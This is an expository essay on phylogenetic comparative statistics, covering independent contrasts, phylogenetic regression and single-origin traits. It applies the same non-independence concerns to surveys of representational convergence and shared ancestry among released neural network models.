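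Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, explained why sampling species at random doesn't make them independent. Suppose two species diverged long ago and now differ in both brain weight and body weight. Two points always lie on a straight line, so they can't show that the two weights are correlated. If each species then gives rise to 100 nearly identical daughter species, a researcher who draws 50 of the 200 at random and treats them as independent will probably find a significant correlation, although there are still only two independent cases.

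Felsenstein also simulated 40 species in two groups of 20, with two traits that evolved independently. An ordinary regression showed a significant relationship between the traits, and a rank correlation, which makes fewer assumptions about the data, was nearly significant (p < 0.065). He calculated that the 40 species were equivalent to about three independent data points.

Some biologists had tried averaging the species in each genus and comparing genera instead. But a genus is not a consistent unit. Felsenstein pointed out that the fruit-fly genus *Drosophila* is thought to be as old as the whole order of primates.

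### Independent contrasts, step by step

Felsenstein analyzed the differences between species instead of the species themselves. Two sister species share all their history until they split, so any difference between them arose afterwards. The difference between another pair of sisters arose on other branches of the tree. If evolution on separate branches is independent, these differences, called contrasts, are independent too.

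Using the deeper splits as well requires a model of how traits change. Felsenstein assumed Brownian motion, in which a trait wanders up or down at random and the variance of its total change is proportional to the length $v$ of the branch. The procedure is then:

1. Find two species $i$ and $j$ at the tips of the tree that share an immediate ancestor $k$.
2. Subtract one trait value from the other and divide by the expected spread, which gives the contrast $(X_i - X_j)/\sqrt{v_i + v_j}$. Do the same for the second trait, subtracting in the same order.
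3. Remove both species and give their ancestor the weighted average
$$X_k = \frac{X_i/v_i + X_j/v_j}{1/v_i + 1/v_j}.$$
4. Lengthen the branch leading to $k$ by $v_iv_j/(v_i+v_j)$, because this average is only an estimate of the ancestor's value.
5. Repeat until one tip remains. A tree of $n$ species gives $n-1$ contrasts.

The order of subtraction is arbitrary, so researchers correlate the contrasts through the origin, without subtracting their averages first:

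$$r = \frac{\sum c_X c_Y}{\sqrt{\sum c_X^2}\,\sqrt{\sum c_Y^2}}.$$

In a hypothetical example, two traits have the values (1, 2) in species A, (2, 1) in B, (9, 8) in C and (8, 9) in D. A and B are sister species, as are C and D. The ordinary correlation between the traits is 0.96, and a standard test that treats the species as independent gives p = 0.04.

Let each branch leading to a species have length 1, and let the two inner branches, which connect the pairs to the common ancestor of all four species, each have length $b$. The sister contrasts have a variance of 2. The ancestors of the two pairs get the values (1.5, 1.5) and (8.5, 8.5). Step 4 lengthens each inner branch to $b + 0.5$, so the contrast between the pairs has a variance of $2b+1$.

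| Contrast | Difference in X and Y | Scaled, $b = 1$ | Scaled, $b = 48.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | −1, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| C − D | 1, −1 | 0.71, −0.71 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| AB − CD | −7, −7 | −4.04, −4.04 | −0.71, −0.71 |
| Correlation | | 0.88 | −0.33 |

The species and their measurements are the same in both cases, but the sign of the correlation depends on the branch lengths.

### Why branch lengths matter

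For this tree, the formula simplifies to

$$r = \frac{24-b}{25+b}.$$

If $b$ is zero, all four species split from one ancestor at the same moment, and the result is the ordinary correlation of 0.96. Treating species as independent assumes a tree of this shape. The correlation falls to zero at $b = 24$ and is negative for larger $b$.

If the inner branches are short, a gap of 7 is larger than Brownian motion would usually produce. Both traits would have changed a lot in the same direction in a short time, so this contrast outweighs the two sister pairs, in which the traits moved in opposite directions. If the inner branches are long, Brownian motion would easily produce a gap of 7, and the three contrasts count equally.

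Branch lengths need to measure expected change, which isn't always proportional to time. Detailed phylogenies were scarce in 1985, and some reviewers found Felsenstein's message "rather nihilistic." As a fallback, he offered a method that a student had suggested. Researchers could use only pairs of species that are certainly close relatives, such as two seals, two whales and two bats, and check whether both traits differ in the same direction within each pair. This sign test doesn't require branch lengths, but it discards at least half the data. It also needs at least six pairs to reach the 5% level, because five pairs would all agree by chance one time in 16.

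Huey, Garland and Turelli (2019) credit Felsenstein's paper with forcing comparative biologists to account for phylogeny in their statistics. But his method does not solve every problem caused by shared ancestry.

### A single deep split can still carry the result

With $b = 1$, the contrast between the two pairs supplies 94% of the total in the denominator of $r$. Without it, the correlation would be −1, so the positive correlation of 0.88 depends entirely on what happened around one split. With only three contrasts, the result isn't significant (p = 0.12), but the same error can still occur with a larger tree.

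Suppose 40 species in two groups give 39 contrasts. Of these, 38 have a typical size of 1 and show no correlation between the two traits, while the deep contrast between the groups has size 5 in both traits. The correlation across all 39 is then $25/(38+25) \approx 0.40$. Its p-value is about 0.01 because the test in effect counts one large event as 39 pieces of evidence.

Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018), in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, simulated two traits evolving independently in two clades, with one abrupt change in each trait on the branch leading to one of the clades. The sizes and directions of the two changes were unrelated. The larger the changes, the more often independent contrasts gave a significant correlation. Resolving the relationships within each clade did not help.

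These data violate the assumption of Brownian motion, and researchers can check for that. Many look for contrasts that are far larger than the rest and drop them. This check is sensible, but one large simultaneous change could be a real instance of one trait affecting the other, and a single instance isn't enough to distinguish that from coincidence.

### Phylogenetic regression and phylogenetic signal

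Most biologists now use phylogenetic regression, which Alan Grafen introduced in 1989. It fits an ordinary line,

$$y_i = \alpha + \beta x_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

but allows the errors $\varepsilon_i$ of related species to be correlated. Under Brownian motion, the covariance between two species' errors is proportional to the length of the history they share. For the four species with inner branches of length 1, the covariance matrix is

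$$V = \sigma^2\begin{pmatrix} 2 & \lambda & 0 & 0\\ \lambda & 2 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 2 & \lambda\\ 0 & 0 & \lambda & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = 1.$$

Each 2 is the distance from the root of the tree to a species, and each 1 is the length of the branch that two sister species share. The fitted slope is 0.88, the same as with independent contrasts. The two methods are equivalent if the model is Brownian motion and every split in the tree produces two branches.

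Pagel's lambda ($\lambda$) multiplies every covariance between species. A value of 1 leaves the tree unchanged, and a value of 0 makes all the species independent. Researchers estimate the value that makes the data most likely. This allows for traits that follow the tree only loosely, but it doesn't solve the problem of singular events. In the example, any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 gives a slope between 0.96 and 0.88. Uyeda and colleagues found that one abrupt change can mislead the analysis both when $\lambda$ is 0 and when it is 1.

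Lambda also serves as a measure of phylogenetic signal, the tendency of related species to resemble one another. Another measure, Blomberg's $K$, starts from two estimates of a trait's variance. $\text{MSE}_0$ ignores the tree, and $\text{MSE}$ allows for the covariances that the tree predicts:

$$K = \frac{\text{observed } \text{MSE}_0/\text{MSE}}{\text{expected } \text{MSE}_0/\text{MSE} \text{ under Brownian motion}}.$$

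$K$ is 1 when relatives are as similar as Brownian motion predicts, and higher when they are more similar. For each trait in the example, $K$ is 1.73 when the inner branches have length 1 and exactly 1 when they have length 48.5. The longer branches therefore fit the data better, and the positive correlation disappears when they are used.

To test whether a signal is real, researchers shuffle the trait values among the species and recompute the contrasts many times. If the real contrasts have a lower variance than those from at least 95% of the shuffles, related species resemble one another more than chance predicts. Four species are too few for this test because their values can be paired in only three ways. Macklin-Cordes and Round cite evidence that lambda is also unreliable with fewer than 20 species.

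A strong signal doesn't always mean that a regression needs correcting. Uyeda and colleagues stress that ordinary regression assumes independent errors, not independent species. If related species have similar values of $y$ only because they have similar values of $x$, the errors can still be independent. Felsenstein noted in 1985 that the problem also doesn't arise if traits respond almost at once to the current environment, because their values then don't depend on the species' history, though he doubted that this happens often.

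A phylogenetic signal does not show that related species resemble each other because of their shared ancestry. Related species often live near each other in similar conditions, which can produce the same pattern.

### Traits that changed only once

Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn (2015) raised the sharpest version of this problem in *The unsolved challenge to phylogenetic correlation tests for categorical characters*. They considered traits that are either present or absent, such as milk and the small bones of the mammalian middle ear. Biologists commonly use Mark Pagel's 1994 method to test for a link between two such traits. It compares a model in which each trait appears and disappears at rates independent of the other trait with one in which those rates depend on the other trait.

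Milk and the middle-ear bones both arose on the branch leading to mammals. This one coincidence is not strong evidence that they are functionally linked, yet Pagel's test returns a highly significant result. *Evolutionary sample size and consilience in phylogenetic comparative analysis* (2021) reports the same result for hair and mammary glands.

Uyeda and colleagues showed how a single coincidence can look like strong evidence that two traits are linked. Suppose each trait arose exactly once, somewhere on a tree whose branches have a total length of $T$. If the traits are independent, the chance that both arose on a particular branch of length $t$ is $(t/T)^2$. If the two always arise together, the chance is $t/T$. The data are therefore $T/t$ times as likely under the second model, or 100 times as likely for a branch that makes up 1% of the tree. Adding species that lack both traits makes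 $T$ larger, which increases this ratio even though neither trait has arisen again.

Finding that two traits both changed only once, on the same short branch, would be a remarkable coincidence if the traits had been picked at random, but biologists rarely pick them that way. They are especially interested in features that define a group, and any two features that define mammals will match perfectly across the evolutionary tree.

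In a second scenario that Maddison and FitzJohn described, one trait arises once, and the other then changes repeatedly, but only within the clade descended from that origin. *Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters* (Boyko and Beaulieu, 2022) simulated 100 data sets for each scenario, using trees of 100 species. The correlated model outperformed the independent one every time, and its average weight was 92.5% in the first scenario and 99.96% in the second.

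Boyko and Beaulieu argue that false correlations between traits result from the choice of models. The usual model of independent traits assumes that a trait changes at the same rates everywhere on the tree, so when one clade behaves differently, the correlated model fits better whether or not the traits are linked. When they added models in which an unobserved factor alters the rates, support for a correlation dropped sharply. This correction is useful, but it can only remove false results and can't provide more independent origins for a trait that evolved once.

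A study of lizard muscle shows how researchers can separate a general pattern from the effect of one unusual group. Earlier work on 22 species had concluded that the proportion of fast muscle fibres evolved in response to how lizards escape predators. Horned lizards, which are unusual in many ways, might have accounted for much of that result. Uyeda and colleagues fitted a model that combined the predator hypothesis with abrupt changes that could occur anywhere on the evolutionary tree. The hypothesis still explained some of the variation, but its support was weaker than before, and the horned lizards had changed more than it predicted.

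Even if a trait has evolved independently many times, that does not establish why it evolved. *What Does the Comparative Method Reveal About Adaptation?* (1994) disputes the claim that comparative methods can distinguish direct selection on a trait from drift, selection on a related trait, or differences in environment.

### The same methods in linguistics

Languages also descend from common ancestors. For decades, linguists allowed for this by choosing a balanced sample, often one language per family, which left out most of the world's languages. Macklin-Cordes and Round recommend phylogenetic methods instead because these use all the data.

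Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, used them to test two proposed regularities. The first is that languages with prefixes tend to have prepositions, while languages with suffixes tend to put the equivalent words after the noun. Among 422 languages, this held between families (a correlation of 0.73). It also held for changes within the tree, where languages that moved towards prefixes tended to move towards prepositions too (a correlation of 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.62).

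The second is that languages with more speakers have more distinct sounds. Across 1,182 languages the ordinary correlation was 0.39, and a link remained between families (0.58). But changes in the number of speakers along the tree were unrelated to changes in the number of sounds (−0.04, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.02). Jäger concludes that geography and historical accident probably explain the pattern, and that a direct causal link is essentially ruled out. That last conclusion may be slightly too strong, because the number of speakers can change greatly within a few generations, so today's figures may be a poor guide to the populations in which the sounds evolved.

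### Universal and local constraints

If a trait has evolved many times, we can then ask how widely the explanation applies. According to *From developmental constraint to evolvability*, biologists in the 1980s who wanted to show that development matters to evolution focused on how it limits the forms that can evolve. John Maynard Smith, Richard Burian and colleagues (1985) set out the main distinctions in *Developmental Constraints and Evolution*. They defined a developmental constraint as a bias or limit that an organism's development places on the variants it can produce.

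A universal constraint follows from physics or from general properties of materials. For example, limbs work as levers, so if a change in a skeleton lets a limb move faster, and nothing else compensates, the limb will exert less force. This is true of any animal with a jointed skeleton, whatever its ancestry. A local constraint applies only within certain lineages, because of how their members develop.

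Comparing species can suggest whether a constraint is universal or local. If a pattern holds in distantly related lineages that develop differently, a universal explanation becomes more plausible. If it is confined to one clade, it could reflect a local constraint or simply inheritance from a common ancestor. Missing forms are especially hard to interpret, because a list of existing animals doesn't show why other forms are absent. The textbook section *Developmental Constraints* notes that there are only about three dozen major animal body plans, although it is easy to imagine others. Those others might be impossible to build, they might have arisen and died out, or no lineage may ever have been in a position to evolve them.

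Selection experiments can distinguish some of these possibilities. For *Developmental constraints versus flexibility in morphological evolution* (2002), Patrícia Beldade, Kees Koops and Paul Brakefield bred butterflies whose wing spots normally grow larger or smaller together. They selected for one large spot and one small spot and produced butterflies with that combination, so development did not prevent the spots from evolving separately.

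A failed breeding experiment is harder to interpret than a successful one. Maynard Smith and Sondhi (1960), in *The Genetics of a Pattern*, tried and failed to breed fruit flies with a consistent difference between the left and right sides in the simple eyes on top of the head. The population may have lacked the necessary genetic variation, or the experiment may have been too short. The failure can't reflect a universal constraint against asymmetry, because many flatfish species consistently have both eyes on the same side of the head. Experiments on one species can reveal a local constraint or refute a proposed universal one, but they can't show that a constraint is universal.

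Convergence, the independent evolution of similar traits, is better evidence of a general cause than similarity among close relatives, which may be inherited. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs evolved similar streamlined bodies from very different ancestors. The physics of drag explains the similarity and applies to any large animal that swims fast. Other shapes can still evolve, but drag makes them slower, so we should expect exceptions among animals that don't depend on speed, such as seahorses.

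Repeated evolution within a single group is weaker evidence. In *A Developmental Analysis of an Evolutionary Trend* (1985), Pere Alberch and Emily Gale reported treating the developing limbs of frogs and salamanders with a drug that blocks cell division. The frogs tended to lose toes from the inner side of the foot and the salamanders from the outer side. Frog and salamander species that have lost toes through evolution mostly show the same difference. If ten frog lineages had each lost the inner toe, a phylogenetic analysis would rightly count ten origins. But all ten would have occurred in animals whose feet develop in the same way, so they would be poor evidence about how other animals lose toes.

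Whether two origins count as independent can also depend on how much detail one uses to describe the trait. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a lens that focuses an image on a retina, and optics explains much of the resemblance. But both inherited light-sensitive proteins from a common ancestor. The nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensing cells in vertebrates and behind them in octopuses. Optics does not require this difference, which reflects how each lineage builds its eye.

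## Surveys of released models and their shared ancestry

Researchers can download thousands of trained networks released by companies and laboratories, feed them the same inputs and compare their activations. Such surveys cover model sizes and training sets that few groups could afford to reproduce, but nobody designed the collection as an experiment. Larger models tend to be newer, deeper, wider and trained on more data, so a trend with size could come from any of these. Many of the models also descend from one another or share a source, so they are not independent samples.

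### Whether better models become more alike

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) makes the boldest claim to come out of such a survey, that networks converge on one shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, whatever their objective, data or input type. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are two kinds of shadow cast by the same world.

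The original study compared vision models with language models on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision model received the pictures and the language model received the captions, so row $i$ of each representation corresponds to the same picture-caption pair. The score for two models is the average share of a pair's ten nearest neighbours that the models have in common, taken at the two layers where it is highest. More capable language models had higher scores.

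Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 language models from three families and 17 vision models from five, giving 204 pairs. They calibrated each pair's maximum score over layers by shuffling the inputs, and correlated the scores with the language models' capability before and after calibration.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
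| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They concluded that models are becoming more alike in which inputs they place near each other, but not in their overall geometry, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. A version of CKA that counts only very close pairs showed no alignment after calibration, so distances didn't match at short range either. When they used videos instead of pictures, neighbour overlap again rose with the language models' capability, but only for the two largest video models.

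The correlation of 0.45 comes from only 12 language models, so the size of the drop from 0.86 is uncertain. Even if the models were independent, the 95% interval for the 0.45 would run from about −0.2 to 0.8.

### Links across the whole set of inputs

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated these two differences with a measure that is global but ignores exact distances. For each model they built the minimum spanning tree, the set of $n-1$ links that connects all $n$ inputs with the smallest total length, and counted the links that two models' trees share. All 204 pairs scored above chance after calibration, and the scores generally rose with model size.

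They then made both measures depend on distance by giving each shared link a weight below 1 if its lengths $\ell_X$ and $\ell_Y$ in the two models differ:

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\ln \ell_X - \ln \ell_Y|}{\tau}\right).$$

Each model's distances are first divided by their own 90th percentile. A 10% difference in length gives a weight of 0.91 when $\tau = 1$, 0.39 when $\tau = 0.1$ and less than 0.0001 when $\tau = 0.01$.

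| Strictness | Neighbour score retained | Tree score retained |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau = 1$ | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| $\tau = 0.1$ | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| $\tau = 0.01$ | 5.8% | 5.5% |

You and colleagues acknowledge that scores have to fall as $\tau$ shrinks. Their better evidence is that the increase in scores with model size also flattened, for both neighbours and trees. They concluded that models converge much more on relations between inputs, near and far, than on distances.

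The percentages for neighbours are close to the 86%, 37% and 6% expected if the differences in length followed an exponential distribution with an average of about 17%. That average might count as fairly good agreement on distances, but judging it requires a baseline from pairs of inputs that neither model links, because distances between unrelated inputs also often vary little in spaces with hundreds of dimensions.

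A larger problem with the evidence for global agreement, which *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) points out, is that a minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, provided no two distances are equal. Suppose the tree lacked the link between input $i$ and its nearest neighbour. Adding that link would create a loop containing another, longer link at $i$. Removing the longer link would leave a shorter tree than the original, so the original could not have been the shortest.

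These nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared, so the tree score is mostly a local measure. The number of remaining shared links still exceeded chance in 93% of model pairs at the middle layers and in all pairs at the last layer, which indicates some global agreement. It is unresolved whether this agreement grows with model size.

### Choices that create or remove the trend

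The same paper also disputes the finding that global convergence vanishes after calibration. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances along a layer's principal directions, the average CKA after shuffling is

$$\frac{\sqrt{R_A R_B}}{n-1}, \qquad R = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

$R$ is roughly the number of directions that share the variance, and it differs between layers. The neighbour overlap expected by chance is the same for every layer.

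An invented example shows why this matters for a maximum over layers. A small model's best layer scores 0.30, and the highest chance level among its layers is 0.10. A large model's best layer scores 0.40 with a chance level of 0.10, but another of its layers has a chance level of 0.30. Calibrating the maximum subtracts about 0.10 from the small model's score and about 0.30 from the large model's, then rescales the results. The calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.14, so the small model now ranks higher, even though the large model's best layer is further above its own chance level.

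The table gives the trend of CKA with language-model size, measured as a rank correlation averaged over vision models.

| Language-model family | Before calibration | After calibrating the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When the comparison used only the middle or last layers, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families, so global convergence remains an open question. The individual trends are also weak evidence, because the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA rows cover only three sizes each, and three models fall into any particular order by chance one time in six.

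Preprocessing can also reverse the size trend, whether similarity is measured by neighbour overlap or CKA. The Platonic study capped extreme activation values before scaling each vector to length 1. In the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, the size trends were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap with capping, and −1.00 and −0.92 without it. This result covers only one model family at one depth, but it undermines the trend that both sides of the dispute had accepted.

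The number of inputs also changes the result. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026), as summarised in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that neighbour overlap collapses on larger image sets unless the number of neighbours grows in proportion, and concluded that the shared structure is coarse. In the October paper's own test, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 photographs to 0.0085 with 16,384. The overlap expected by chance fell faster, so the measured overlap went from about twice the chance level to about 14 times.

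The score falls partly because the ten nearest of 16,384 photographs are much more alike than the ten nearest of 256, so models have to agree on finer distinctions to score well. But the size of the fall depends on which models are compared. Over the same range, the fitted trends imply a loss of about 4% for two Pythia models with different seeds, nearly 60% for two vision models and over 90% for a vision model and a language model. Models that differ only in seed agree on fine distinctions between photographs, while vision and language models agree mainly on broad groupings, much as Koepke and colleagues concluded.

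*From Plato to Aristotle* explains the whole dispute by ranking the criteria from strong to weak. If two models agree on every distance, they also agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on every input's neighbours and on the spanning tree. Models can agree on any of these without agreeing on every distance. Taken literally, the Platonic hypothesis is that models agree on all distances, but the main evidence for it is neighbour overlap, a much weaker property.

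Stretching the distances between inputs can lower CKA without changing any input's nearest neighbours, and the paper proves that two idealised learners with different objectives end up differing in this way. The released models do not. Across 136 pairs, allowing any order-preserving stretch explained only about 0.1% more of the discrepancy than a straight-line fit did. Most of the remaining discrepancy came from differences in which inputs were further apart.

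### A survey of 162 vision models

A single score for two models doesn't reveal what they share. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke each model's representation into parts and measured how often each part recurs. They showed 162 models the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and took the activations just before the output layer. For each model they computed a table $S$ of similarities between photographs and approximated it by

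$$S \approx WW^\top,$$

where $W$ has 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column, which they call a dimension, gives every photograph a weight. One dimension might give high weights to animals and another to red things.

They matched the dimensions of every two models one to one. The universality score of dimension $k$ in model $m$ is its average squared cosine with its partners in the other 161 models:

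$$U_{m,k} = \frac{1}{161}\sum_{m' \neq m}\cos^2\!\big(w_{m,k},\,w_{m',\pi(k)}\big),$$

where $\pi(k)$ is the partner of $k$ in model $m'$. Because weights are never negative, unrelated dimensions also have a positive cosine, so they rescaled the scores to put shuffled photographs at zero.

The 8,100 dimensions scored between 0.0003 and 0.54, while untrained networks scored near zero. Repeated analyses of the same model had a median agreement of 0.84. With that as the ceiling, the most universal dimension reached 64% of it. The ceiling seems to come from refitting $W$ to one trained network with new random starting values. If so, it doesn't include variation between training seeds, and two copies of a model trained with different seeds might score well below 0.84.

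People who looked at the photographs that scored highest on each dimension found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. In most of the universal dimensions, the common theme was a kind of object or concept. However, universality was almost unrelated to how much a dimension contributed to the model's similarity table, so the idiosyncratic dimensions make up about as much of a model's geometry as the shared ones.

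Mahner and colleagues checked whether the result depended on which photographs and models they used. The rank correlation with the original scores was 0.81 with a different set of photographs, 0.97 with random samples of 32 models and 0.83 with whole model families left out. Leaving out families is the most relevant check, but their list groups models mainly by architecture, such as ResNet or ViT. If the exclusions followed those labels, the remaining families still shared much of their training data, since at least 64 of the 162 models had learned to classify the same ImageNet photographs.

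Some subsets of the models come close to varying only one factor. Among the 64 ImageNet classifiers, architecture had no significant effect on universality, though the interval for the share of variation it explains extends up to 29%. Twenty-five ResNet-50 networks had the same architecture and data but different tasks, such as recognising objects, estimating depth or removing noise. The type of task explained about 60% of the differences between them, and the networks that classified objects and scenes had the most universal dimensions. Task therefore mattered a great deal in this well-controlled subset, although the paper's conclusion that no single factor accounts for universality is fair for the collection as a whole.

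A model's average universality did not correlate with its ImageNet accuracy or its number of weights. The Platonic hypothesis would suggest a positive correlation with both.

The survey also compared the models with the brains of two macaques, which share no weights, code or training set with the models and so are a more independent case than another ImageNet classifier would be. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted recordings from the macaques' visual cortex (a correlation of 0.74). Within individual models, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted the recordings better than the other half. Universal dimensions also better predicted which of three pictures people would pick as the odd one out, but this is weaker evidence because people chose the categories that many of the models learned.

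### Training objective and the choice of images

Models that are similar on one set of images may not be similar on another. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) tests this with 64 vision models and 23 image sets. For each set, the researchers computed the CKA similarity of all 2,016 pairs of models, then correlated the scores from one set with those from another. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models most alike on photographs of flowers are also the most alike on medical scans.

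The average correlation was 0.76. It was highest among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, and lowest between models trained on captions and models trained on labels. Architecture and size made less difference. The correlation measures how consistent the similarities between models are across image sets, not how similar the models are. Models trained on captions were the most similar to one another, but their similarities carried over less reliably to new image sets.

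The effects of training objective and training data are hard to separate here. Only caption-trained models were trained on the largest datasets, and none of them were trained on ImageNet. Every model trained on the larger ImageNet-21k learned from labels. The 25 ResNets trained on identical data are evidence that the objective has an effect, though on a different outcome.

The study also found that the link between performance and similarity depends on the images. Accurate models nearly always had similar representations on sets with a single subject, such as flowers, but many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar ones on ImageNet. Anyone who claims that capable models converge therefore has to specify the inputs as well as the measure.

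### Why a count of models overstates the evidence

Released models can share ancestry in at least four ways. Developers fine-tune existing weights, reuse code and training recipes, train on the same public data, and train new models on the outputs of older ones (distillation). Distillation can pass on traits that don't appear to be in the text. In one experiment, student models acquired their teacher's favourite animal by training on lists of numbers the teacher had generated.

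Suppose $N$ models fall into families of $k$, and the correlation between members of one family on some property is $r$. An average over all the models is then about as precise as an average over

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

independent models. For the 12 language models in the Platonic comparison, with about four per family and an assumed $r$ of 0.8, this gives 3.5. Pairing them with 17 vision models produces 204 scores but no new language models.

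Model families can also help, because comparing a small and a large model from one family holds much of the training recipe constant. An independent contrast in biology similarly uses only what changed after two species split. The number of families limits how strong this evidence can be. If size had no effect, three families would all still show an increase by chance one time in eight.

### Release date, family and architecture

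*What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) examined ancestry more directly. It compared 43 language models from ten families: seven of Transformers, two of state-space models (recurrent designs such as Mamba) and one of another recurrent type, RWKV-7. Each model processed about 7,700 artificial sentences that varied in 12 features, such as the type of relative clause, the verb and the frequency of certain words.

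For each layer, they modelled the distance between sentences $i$ and $j$ as

$$\hat D_{ij} = \sqrt{\delta_{ij}^\top\, M\, \delta_{ij}},$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ lists how much the two sentences differ in each feature and $M$ is a fitted matrix of weights. They then shuffled one feature at a time and recorded how much worse the predictions became. The 12 resulting numbers form the layer's linguistic signature. Two models are similar if their signatures change in similar ways from the first layer to the last, allowing for differences in depth.

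Jalouzot and colleagues used the same kind of model to find out which facts about two language models predict the distance between them. Release date was the strongest predictor, followed by family. The number of weights, the amount of training text and depth were weaker predictors, and architecture class added little.

The result for architecture is weaker than one would expect from a sample of 43. Every family has a single architecture class, so a model's family determines its class, and only one family represents RWKV. Release date, as the researchers acknowledge, also stands in for training methods, data and design choices that changed together over the years. They left out one Pythia model partly because its results didn't match those of neighbouring Pythia models. They suspected a corrupted file and may be right, but excluding a model because it differs from its relatives makes the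 family effect look stronger.

One example from the survey suggests how training data can link model families. A layer of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model had its closest match outside the Pythia family in a Mamba model, and its most distant match in Qwen3-4B, which is a Transformer like Pythia. Pythia and Mamba have different architectures, but their developers trained both on the Pile, a public collection of text. The close match could come from convergence across architectures or from the shared data, and the survey can't separate the two.

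In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) found a similar family pattern in the circuits that language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters use to compute which of two numbers is larger. Qwen models of different sizes used much the same circuit, in which a few attention heads write the relevant signal. In other families, the information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components.

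Agreement among the Qwen models is roughly one piece of evidence, however many sizes agree, because they share a developer and much of a training recipe. The disagreement is more informative, because a single family with a different circuit refutes the claim that all capable language models compare numbers in this way. A counterexample does this even if it isn't statistically independent of the other results.

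### Working out which models are related

Developers often don't disclose where a model came from. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, infer relationships from outputs, with a method from population genetics. A prompt plays the part of a gene, and the possible continuations play the part of its variants, or alleles. If $P_A(a \mid g)$ is how often model A continues prompt $g$ with $a$, then

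$$S_{AB} = \frac{\sum_{g,a} P_A(a\mid g)\,P_B(a\mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g,a} P_A(a\mid g)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{g,a} P_B(a\mid g)^2}}, \qquad D_{AB} = -\ln S_{AB}.$$

If model A produces two continuations of a prompt 80% and 20% of the time, and model B produces them 60% and 40% of the time, their similarity is 0.94 and their distance is 0.06. If model C produces them 10% and 90% of the time, its distance from A is 1.06.

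Yax and colleagues used 128 prompts cut from mathematical text or code and sampled each one 32 times. They compared only the first four characters of each answer, because models divide words into tokens differently. The neighbour-joining algorithm turns the distances between models into a tree by repeatedly joining models that are close to each other and far from the rest. The method largely recovered the known families among 111 open and 45 closed models. It also recovered the correct branching for five Mistral models whose descent is public.

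Similar outputs don't prove that models share ancestry, since two unrelated models will continue a proof in the same way if both get it right. Neighbour joining also produces a tree even when the real history wasn't one, so a model distilled from two teachers still gets a single place on it. Using distances based on output similarity to correct a survey of model behaviour for shared ancestry might therefore remove similarities that arose independently, along with inherited ones.

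Researchers can test for shared ancestry more sharply when both models have public weights and the same shape. The order of a layer's hidden units is arbitrary, so if two models began from independent random weights, unit 17 in one has no special connection to unit 17 in the other. A researcher can correlate the incoming weights of units with the same number, average over the layer, and repeat this after shuffling the units of one model. Comparing the original score with the shuffled scores gives a p-value, as in the calibration of similarity scores.

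A small value means that the models share starting weights, either because one descends from the other or both used the same seed. Training on the same data doesn't produce a false alarm, because it doesn't make similar units more likely to have the same position in both models. For the same reason, the test can't detect shared data or distillation. Reordering a copy's units could also hide it from the test. The researcher would then have to match the units first, and unrelated models could look related because they learned similar features from similar data.

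### From species to models, part by part

The biological methods need a tree, branch lengths and a model of how traits change. Released models have a counterpart to each, with important differences.

| Biology | Released models | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Species | One released model | Well, though some models have thousands of near-copies |
| Clade | All models fine-tuned from one base model | Well |
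| Extinct common ancestor | The base model | Better than in biology, because it is often available to measure |
| Branch length | Training since the split | Partly; a short fine-tuning run can change some properties a lot and others hardly at all |
| Related species with similar development | Sizes of one family, each trained from scratch | Partly; they share a recipe and data but no weights |
| Exchange of genes between lineages | Distillation, merging of weights, shared data | Far more common than among animals |

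Model descent differs most from biological descent in that a model may have many parents, since developers can average the weights of several fine-tuned models or distil one model from several teachers. Shared training data also connect families that have no weights in common, such as Pythia and Mamba. These data act both like genes, because they are passed from one model to the next, and as the environment to which every model adapts.

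Phylogenetic regression could still work, because it requires only the covariance between errors, and this needn't come from a tree. One could write

$$V = \sigma_w^2 K_w + \sigma_d^2 K_d + \sigma_c^2 K_c + \sigma_e^2 I,$$

where the entries of $K_w$, $K_d$ and $K_c$ measure how much weight history, data and code each two models share, and $I$ covers whatever is specific to one model. None of the surveys described here fitted a regression of this kind. Estimating three sorts of kinship from ten families would be difficult, and developers rarely publish enough about their data to fill in $K_d$.

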